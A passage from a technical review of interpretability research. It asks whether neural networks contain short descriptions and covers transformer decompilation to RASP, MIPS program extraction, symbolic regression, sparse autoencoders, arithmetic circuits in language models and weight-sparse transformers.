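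Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) apply this test to small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translate each network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP they designed for this purpose, and then shorten the resulting program, which is usually enormous. The concepts are rules that map inputs to outputs, but the programs are also evidence of how the network computes them, since their lines correspond to paths through the network.

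### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each position of its input. The stream begins as the sum of two lists, one for the symbol at that position and one for the position itself. Attention heads then add weighted averages of what this and earlier positions contain, and small networks called MLP layers add numbers computed from the position's own stream. Because layers only add to the stream, it remains a sum, and one can trace each term back through the network.

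D-RASP gives each path its own variable. A program starts with "token", which has one entry for every symbol in the alphabet and marks the current symbol with a 1, and "pos", which does the same for positions. Four operations produce everything else:

- "select" scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one;
- "aggregate" turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable;
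- element-wise operations apply a function separately at each position;
- "project" converts a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

These variables are easier to read than neurons. The average of "token" over several positions, for example, lists the share of each symbol.

Layer normalisation is an obstacle because it divides the stream by its spread. The spread depends on all the terms together, so they no longer pass through separately. Huang and her co-authors therefore replace the spread with a constant, which they train to keep the outputs as close as possible to the originals. They prove that if this replacement does not change the outputs, some D-RASP program computes exactly what the network computes, and one can calculate that program directly from the weights.

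That program can be very long. A network with four layers of four heads starts with two variables. In each layer, every head adds an averaged copy of each variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five, and the MLP then doubles it. The fourth layer therefore receives 2,000 variables. Each of its heads needs a "select" line for every pair of them, which is four million lines per head, and the whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

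The evidence of simplicity is how much of the program the researchers can remove. The translation alone is not evidence, because the theorem applies equally to a network that has memorised a table.

### Pruning and simplifying

To find out which parts matter, Huang and colleagues put a gate on every connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Training then adjusts all the gates at once, with a penalty for each open gate and another for any change in the network's outputs. The team first prunes connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally single "select" lines, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

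The remaining lines still contain matrices and functions taken from the network. Where possible, the method replaces them with entries from a library, such as "attend to the preceding position" or "attend to positions with the same symbol". If no entry works, the method simplifies the matrix to a few whole numbers, or the researchers inspect the matrix themselves.

Different penalties give programs of different lengths. The team keeps the shortest one that agrees with the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The two agree on an input only if they match at every position that matters for the task. When the network copies 100 symbols and adds an end marker, the program must match it at all 101 positions. If errors were independent, doing so on 90% of such inputs would require the program to match the network about 99.9% of the time at each position.

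### What the programs look like

One task is to name the most frequent symbol in a string. The extracted program has three lines:

1. Average "token" over all positions with equal weights.
2. Give each symbol a score that rises with its share.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities.

In the string b a b c b a, counting a marker at each end, b makes up 3/8 of the symbols, a 2/8 and c 1/8, so b gets the highest score. The team extracted equivalent programs from a one-layer network and from the four-layer network, whose full translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines respectively.

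Another program copies a string in which no symbol occurs twice. Suppose the input is 14 23 6 9. Each position first stores the symbol before it, so the position containing 6 stores 23. After writing 23, the network looks for the position that stored 23 and outputs the symbol there, 6. Special rules handle the start and the end. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models, where they call it an induction head.

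The program works on inputs of any length, but only if the symbols are distinct. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would have stored it, and there would be no way to determine which one to follow. In a harder version of the task, which used random strings of only two symbols, none of the networks generalised to longer inputs.

A program for nested brackets shows how a network can count with averages. The program must decide which symbols may come next when brackets can be nested at most four deep. The network computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the sequence. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the sequence's length and can serve as the unit of counting. Another opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share.

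### Which networks the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150 to measure length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. They did this because of a conjecture that transformers generalise in this way on tasks that have a short RASP program. If they do so because they contain such a program, decompilation should work for the networks that generalise to longer inputs and fail for the others.

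The team used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the network had to list every symbol that could come next.

| Tasks | Best network generalises to longer inputs | Networks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The team also examined networks with other architectures and networks from earlier stages of training. Of 31 networks for the algorithmic tasks, the method decompiled the 13 that solved at least 90% of the longest inputs and none of the other 18.

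Generalisation and successful decompilation matched less closely when the team trained one configuration for each of the eight tasks from ten random starting points. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and the method decompiled 56, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

The programs were fairly stable. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. Different sets of connections can give the same program because a program does not record which head or layer carries out each step.

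### Failures and limits

The method failed on five formal languages where a network had generalised, each time because of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the spread, and replacing the spread with any constant changed the outputs on more than 10% of inputs. One of the five was the language of brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve. Another was the language of strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four, although the method had decompiled a network for multiples of two. These tasks have short programs, but their networks may use the division in layer normalisation as a step in the algorithm.

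The networks in the main comparison were also atypical, because for each task the team tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the network that generalised best. With one configuration for a counting task, only one of ten starting points led to a network that generalised. The results therefore show that training can produce short programs, but not how often it does.

A program with few lines can still take many bits to write down, because a line may contain a whole matrix. The sorting task uses 150 different numbers, so a matrix that scores every pair of them has 22,500 entries. The pattern is simple, since numbers slightly above the current one score highest, but no library entry matches the scores. Across all extracted programs, library entries replaced only 34% of the "select" operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP functions.

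The networks had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but leave this to future work.

### From recurrent networks to Python

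In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extract ordinary Python code from recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, is a first step towards the conversion that Tegmark and Omohundro's safety proposal requires. A recurrent network has an internal list of numbers called the hidden state. One function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input element, and another computes the output from the hidden state.

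MIPS looks for a small set of distinct states behind these continuous numbers. It has four steps:

1. Find the smallest network that solves the task with 100% accuracy.
2. Transform its weights into a simpler form that computes the same function.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Write out the update and output functions as tables, and search for the shortest formulas that reproduce them.

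If the hidden states have the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. Each value is 0.2 plus 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5), so the program can store the whole numbers instead. When the hidden states represent bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit labels to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 4! = 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10^13 for four, so this search soon becomes impractical.

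In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit is the current digit of the sum, and the other is the carry, which is 1 when at least two of the three bits being added are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program starts with the lowest digits, 1 and 1, and writes 0 with a carry of 1. It then adds the next digits, 1 and 0, to the carry, and again writes 0 with a carry of 1. It writes that carry as the third digit, which gives 100, or 4 in decimal. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set.

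Simplifying the weights makes the extracted programs much easier to read. For a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program passes the numbers along a row of five variables and adds them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The team compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from the same period, which saw example lists and had three attempts per task to write Python code that solved it. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that it did not. The team had discarded every task that its networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures were on networks that worked.

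Some of these failures were near misses, in which noise in the hidden states put a few wrong numbers into the table, so the search found no formula that fitted all the entries. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous variables, which MIPS cannot represent.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Applied to one component of a network, it can describe an internal variable without analyzing the weights. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that records a chosen component's inputs and outputs, fits formulas to them, and can replace the component with a formula.

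The search works like evolution. It changes and recombines formulas, and records the most accurate one at each level of complexity, measured by the number of operations, variables and constants. To choose among these, it computes how much accuracy each addition buys:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / added complexity.

In one experiment, raising the complexity from 16 to 18 cut the error from 0.0260 to 0.0128, for a score of 0.35. Raising it to 20 cut the error only to 0.0125, for a score of 0.01, so the rule selected the formula of complexity 18.

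That formula came from a graph neural network trained to predict how four particles move. One part of the network computes a message for every pair of particles, a second adds up the messages each particle receives, and a third turns the sum into an acceleration. The forces on a particle also add up, so the messages have to carry information about the forces between pairs. When a message has exactly as many numbers as the force has components, it must be a linear transformation of the force.

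Splitting the network this way makes the search much easier. If there are a million candidate formulas for the messages and a million for the final step, searching for both together would mean checking a trillion combinations, rather than the two million candidates in separate searches. According to Tan and colleagues, Cranmer and others introduced the approach in 2020 and used it to discover a new empirical formula about the density of dark matter.

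The SymTorch experiments tested several versions of the network on four force laws. For each law, the team tried to recover two components of the message, for a total of eight formulas per version.

| Version of the network | Correct formulas out of 8 | Error, electric charges | Error, 1/r² force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers per message | 4 | 18.2 | 24.1 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 6 | 18.1 | 21.7 |
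| Reduced to 2 numbers during training | 8 | 19.4 | 23.8 |
| 2 numbers per message from the start | 8 | 19.1 | 25.3 |

All four versions predicted the motion about equally well, but only those restricted to two numbers yielded every force law. The unrestricted network may spread the force over many of its 100 numbers, and the researchers fitted formulas only to the two most important ones. The scoring was also lenient, since a formula could count as correct even if it had a small extra constant or covered only one of the two directions. The researchers also supplied the distance between the particles as a variable, which makes the formulas considerably shorter.

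In other experiments, much of the formula was built into the training. One network learned from only ten data points how heat spreads along a rod, but training also penalised it for violating the heat equation. The formula extracted from it, sin(3.144·x)·e^(−1.981·t), is very close to the exact solution, sin(π·x)·e^(−1.974·t).

A formula extracted from a network can also describe the world better than it describes the network. Tan and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, and replaced its central component with fitted formulas. These differed from the true equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates. The formulas had almost twice the network's squared error on data from the same trajectory as the training data, but they predicted substantially better than the network on average over 200 new trajectories. They therefore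 did not reproduce the network's mistakes.

Formulas fitted to language models are harder to interpret. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct multiplied two three-digit numbers, x0 and x1, the selected formula was

x1 · (x0 + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0))).

The fraction is usually tiny compared with x0, so the model mostly multiplies correctly. Tan and her co-authors interpret the deviation as a sign of systematic errors, but the sine of a three-digit number has no obvious connection to how a model handles digits. The fraction may just be a fit to scattered mistakes. The plain product was also a candidate, but the selection rule did not pick it.

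They also replaced MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas, after compressing each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight. Replacing the layer that mattered least raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.44. Replacing four layers raised it by up to 3 points. The replacements make the model faster but less accurate, and most of the loss in accuracy comes from the compression. The formulas do not faithfully describe what the layers compute.

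Accurate predictions do not guarantee that there is a law to extract. Tan and colleagues describe 2025 work by Vafa and others on transformers that predicted planetary orbits accurately. Symbolic regression on their predictions recovered a different apparent force law for each sample, rather than Newton's law of gravitation.

### Reading a failed extraction

When an extraction fails, the network may contain no short program, the program may be short only in a language that wasn't searched, or the search may have missed it. More searching can't settle this in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. A successful extraction is much easier to interpret, since anyone can run the program and compare its outputs with the network's.

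Comparing networks trained on the same task narrows down why the method fails. Two of Huang and colleagues' networks copied strings of distinct symbols perfectly at the lengths used in training. The method decompiled the two-layer network, which also copied 99.1% of the longest strings correctly, but failed on the four-layer network, which copied none of them correctly. D-RASP can evidently express a short solution to this task, and the search can find it. The extra layers probably don't fully explain the failure either, because the method decompiled four-layer networks trained on other tasks. The failure therefore suggests that the four-layer network copies strings in a different way.

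But the test inputs complicate this comparison. About two thirds of them were longer than any training input, and on these the program had to reproduce the errors of a network that could no longer do the task. To check this effect, the team took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and required agreement only at the training lengths. The method now succeeded for three of them, so it had failed earlier because these networks behaved erratically on long inputs. For the other three, agreement was still near zero once a constant had replaced the spread that layer normalisation divides by. These three are better evidence that a network can solve a task without a short program, although a program that included the division might still be short.

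For parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, no network generalised, so there was no successful extraction to compare with. Even at the training lengths, the best network for addition was right on 50.0% of inputs and the best one for parity on 93.9%, so neither had fully learned its task. We can learn little about the method or about parity from failing to extract a parity program from a network that does not compute parity.

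MIPS, by contrast, extracted parity from a recurrent network. Finding the most frequent symbol takes three lines in D-RASP, which works with averages, but MIPS failed on it because the recurrent network used continuous variables. A similar case is one of the five formal languages the decompiler failed on, which contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A Python program needs to remember only one bit to recognize this language, but theorists have shown that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express it.

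GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 11 tasks where MIPS failed, including finding the largest number seen so far. These functions therefore have short descriptions, and MIPS failed either because the networks compute them in a complicated way or because its search was too weak. GPT-4 Turbo's programs don't show which, because it wrote them without looking at the networks. The near misses suggest that the search was too weak in at least some cases.

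Researchers can test an extraction method on a network built from a known program. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts RASP programs into transformer weights, and several groups have tried to recover the programs from those weights. If a method fails on such a network, the lack of a short program can't be the reason. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on trained networks, because Tracr's weights mirror the program's structure and trained weights are usually much less orderly.

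## How far the evidence reaches in large vision and language models

Researchers rarely have a known program to check an extracted description against when they study networks that classify photographs or write text, and they cannot test these networks on every possible input. They have therefore mostly described parts of the networks, such as single neurons, directions in a layer's activity, or the components behind one narrow behaviour. The concepts in this work are mainly internal variables. Descriptions differ enormously in length depending on whether they cover one variable, all the variables in a layer, or the computation that connects them.

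### Circuits and formulas for single neurons

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They collected images that strongly activated a neuron, then traced the weights connecting it to earlier neurons. Neurons in the first layers responded to edges and textures, and later ones to eyes, wheels or windows. One neuron that responded to cars received strong input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, with these parts arranged as in a real car. The same edge detectors also helped detect faces and buildings.

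The rule "windows, body and wheels in the right places" is short and readable, and it describes how the neuron works, because anyone can find the connections in the weights. But it doesn't specify how strongly each part counts or what else activates the neuron, so there is no measure of how closely the rule matches the neuron's behavior.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, measured how well such rules fit. They took the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, and images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts. For each neuron, a search joined up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One resulting formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search maximised the intersection over union,

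IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds).

A neuron counted as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its value was highest. The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with up to ten. If the neuron and the formula cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that the formula covers about 18% of the neuron's active pixels. It would cover 0.5% by chance, so the formulas do capture part of what activates the neurons. Ten concepts and the operators between them take only about 115 bits to write down, but the resulting formula matches the neuron's active pixels poorly. Even a formula with a perfect IoU would not describe how the neuron's value varies above and below the threshold.

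Longer formulas sometimes corrected a misleading label. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, but not to football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful neurons, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detected vertical rails, which the list of concepts did not include.

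A formula can describe a neuron well even if the neuron isn't useful. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The neurons that were easiest to describe in this network had learned shortcuts. One, for example, made the network more likely to answer "contradicts" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

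Because the search kept only the ten best formulas at each step, it could miss better ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this weakness and breaks the IoU down into finer quantities, but still measures fit by IoU. Even with a better search, formulas can only use concepts on the list, and a polysemantic neuron still represents more than one thing.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

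The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activity is a point in a plane, and the network stores three features in directions 120° apart. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1. Measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two features are active with strength 1, each measures only 0.5, and when all three are equally active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

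Sparse autoencoders try to undo this overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_j and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ z_j · d_j.

Here b is a constant, and most of the strengths z_j are zero. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction, and either a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, often using a language model to help. Early dictionaries contained features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later work applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

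Even when features have short labels, such as "legal terminology", the dictionary that defines them is long. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, where each activation has 2,304 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a single activation takes about 36,900 bits. Listing its 80 active features and their strengths takes about 2,200 bits, which gives an approximate description of the activation that is roughly 17 times shorter.

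The directions take 170 million numbers, and the part that computes the strengths takes another 170 million. Dictionaries of this size for all 26 of the model's layers would together hold about 8.8 billion numbers, more than three times as many as the model. At ten words per label, the labels for one layer would be longer than *War and Peace*.

Neither the labels nor the dictionary describes how features in one layer produce those in the next. Two neighbouring layers with dictionaries of this size have 5.4 billion possible connections between them. Some researchers have traced circuits through such features, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that one method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another method gave cleaner circuits for commercial models, but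 it had to compute a separate circuit for each prompt and did not fully explain what the attention heads attend to. As with interaction formulas, a short description of how the model handles one input may not reveal its general rule.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstruction is never exact, and earlier work suggests that the error falls towards a constant above zero as the dictionary grows. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with two to nine billion weights. A linear map from the original activation to the error accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. The part of the error that this map predicts may contain features that a larger dictionary would learn.

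The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features per token was fixed. Dictionaries trained on the nonlinear part were less accurate, and their features were less interpretable. Large dictionaries also did poorly on the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues tested whether this remainder matters to the model's output by inserting the imperfect activations into the model. Both parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. The nonlinear part therefore contains information the model uses, or at least its absence disturbs later layers.

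Training a dictionary on a narrower range of inputs helps only up to a point. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general ones, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear.

How much performance survives also depends on where researchers insert the reconstruction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the activations of each layer of Qwen3-1.7B in turn. The reconstructions preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, markedly less in the next three, and gradually more after that. Allowing more active features hardly changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. A reconstruction can therefore score well on variance explained and still make the model's predictions worse.

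A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the right features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features.

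On real language models, where the true features are unknown, the team compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. Some versions kept their directions at or near their random starting values, while others used random weights to determine which inputs activated each feature.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
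| Accuracy of the features' labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing specific facts by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The trained features may still be closer to the variables the model computes with, but these tests can barely detect that. An accurate label for a feature is weak evidence that the model uses that feature in its computation.

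Editing a feature is a more direct test of whether the model uses it, but the result is easy to misread. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns that replacing an activation with its edited reconstruction also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect combines the effects of the edit and of that loss. Keeping the original activation and adding only the change in the feature avoids this problem.

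Even then, an edit can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. The review describes a 2024 case in which the edited direction had two components. The first correlated with the concept but was not connected to the output, while the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. Moving a signal from the first to the second changed the answer, although the unedited model computed its answer in another way.

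### Features with more than one dimension

Sparse autoencoders are also built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction that varies only in strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports features that need at least two directions. In several language models, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that require adding days or months, much as the small transformer used circles for modular addition. A dictionary can give each day its own direction, but it then has seven unrelated entries instead of one circular variable.

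*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the circle of weekdays works more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. The paper tested the natural reading that points between two days represent times of day, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the change in later layers and in the output. The steps had little effect near each day but changed the output quickly between days.

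Mentioning a clock time in the sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. When the team moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of the hour hardly changed, but moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In almost 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, with empty space between the clusters.

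This result favours a symbolic description of the variable, because "one of seven days" is simpler than a position on a continuous curve. It also shows that a neat geometric picture can mislead, since the curve fitted all seven observed points but most of it did not correspond to anything in the model.

### Two accounts of arithmetic

Arithmetic is one of the few tasks that follow a short rule and have also been analyzed in detail in large models. Two teams studied it in nearly the same models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

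Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts that language models such as Llama3-8B use for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem and observed how the answer changed. When they kept only the components that mattered and replaced everything else with average values, the model retained 96% of its performance on average. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for each operation.

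Each of these neurons follows a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third does the same for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics and classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. The classification was fairly lenient, since a neuron qualified if its strongest inputs overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted.

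Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models represent whole numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number by nine values, with two coordinates on each of four circles and one along a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, and together with the line they form a generalised helix. The models appear to combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, then use that to produce the answer.

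For 36 + 48, the numbers lie at 216° and 288° on the circle of ten. Their angles add up to 504°, or 144° after removing a full turn, the position of numbers ending in 4. On the circle of 100, the sum lies at 302.4°. Both 84 and 184 have this position, but they lie at different points on the line.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then inserted the fitted helix's values for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with nine values. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose summary and 7.86 for the complete activation. The model evidently represents more about a number than the helix contains.

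The two accounts overlap. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 follows a narrow rule, but its activity is also a periodic function of the sum, like those in the trigonometric formula. A rule that favours a range of answers could similarly come from the line or the circle with period 100. The approximate cosets in networks for modular addition can also be described both ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the variables that many neurons share, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. The two groups still disagree about whether the periodic features are the main method or, as Nikankin and colleagues believe, part of a more complex mechanism.

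The choice greatly affects description length. If each neuron's rule and effect took 50 bits, the 3,200 rules for addition would take 160,000 bits. A table of all sums up to 1,000 takes about five million bits, so the bag of heuristics is a much shorter description of the task. The helix method is far shorter still, at a few lines, but those lines do not specify how the neurons carry it out.

A complete description would also have to cover the models' errors. The fidelity of the formula "a + b" equals the model's accuracy, which is 98.0% for Llama3.1-8B and 80.5% for GPT-J on the 10,000 problems with numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues investigate when and why the heuristics fail, but both teams ran their main causal tests on problems the models solved correctly. The rules behind GPT-J's wrong answers, about a fifth of the total, could therefore be much longer.

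### Training for sparse weights

The methods described so far look for simple structure after ordinary training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training to make simple structure more likely. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. About one weight in a thousand was nonzero in their sparsest transformers. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread one variable across many parts of the network.

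The sparse and ordinary models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning method searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was held at its average value. When the models had the same overall prediction loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the ordinary model's.

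The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the type of closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth from the average number of opening brackets in the preceding text. This average falls as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The description is therefore faithful enough to predict new mistakes, which is stronger evidence for it than agreement with the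 original examples.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Increasing the total number of weights can improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the abilities of leading models.

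The three circuits analysed by hand were ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The simplified account of the bracket circuit leaves out components with 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. Some parts of the circuits also did other things when the network processed other text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, checked individual weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those places. A function passed only if restoring the weight just where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to apply to no more than half of the text and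 hold up on ten new samples.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable short description more than sixfold, but about nine in ten of the weights that remained after it still had none. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

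These experiments show that small language models can do some tasks with short mechanisms, but ordinary training produced much larger circuits for the same tasks at the same loss. Gao and colleagues have early evidence that the sparse and ordinary models at least use similar variables. They trained a sparse model together with a translation between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the type of quotation mark encoded in the sparse model's activations and translated the change, the ordinary model's probability of closing with the other mark rose sharply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

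### The case against short descriptions

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the search for such mechanisms wrongly assumes that a model's behaviour has a short explanation. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they think a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, is unlikely to capture its behaviour. If it could, the model could probably have been far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that follow no simple rule, and that a summary without those cases omits what matters most for safety.

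A network's size alone does not show whether its behaviour has a short description. The weights of the small transformer for modular addition take 3.6 million bits at 16 bits each, but a formula of about 100 bits reproduced nearly all of its behaviour. That network could have been far smaller, as the argument implies, but nobody has replaced a large language model with a short formula.

The argument is also stronger against a short description of the whole model than against short descriptions of its concepts. Suppose a terabyte model contained a million concepts, each described in one kilobyte. The descriptions would total a gigabyte, a thousandth of the model's size. A person could read any one of them, but not all of them. Many of the concepts could therefore be simple even if the model as a whole had no simple explanation.

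Hinton's remark shows that people failed to find good rules by hand, but a moderately short program that nobody thought of may still exist. The point about rare cases has more support, because the two-part code favours storing more exceptions as the data set grows. The evidence from large models fits this, since formulas for neurons miss most of the active pixels, and dictionaries recover common features but miss rare ones.

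Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record of disappointing results. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image produced results that barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to respond to one pattern, but the pattern disappeared on a different data set. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The partly random autoencoders of 2026 are a further disappointing result. The bracket circuit, also published after the article, is a counterexample, though from a small model.

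They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and using them to control behaviour. A test reported in the review by Lamsiyah and colleagues supports this for practical purposes. When steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language, directions calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for sparse autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference. Steering also does not require knowing how the model computes anything, so its success is not evidence for or against short mechanisms.

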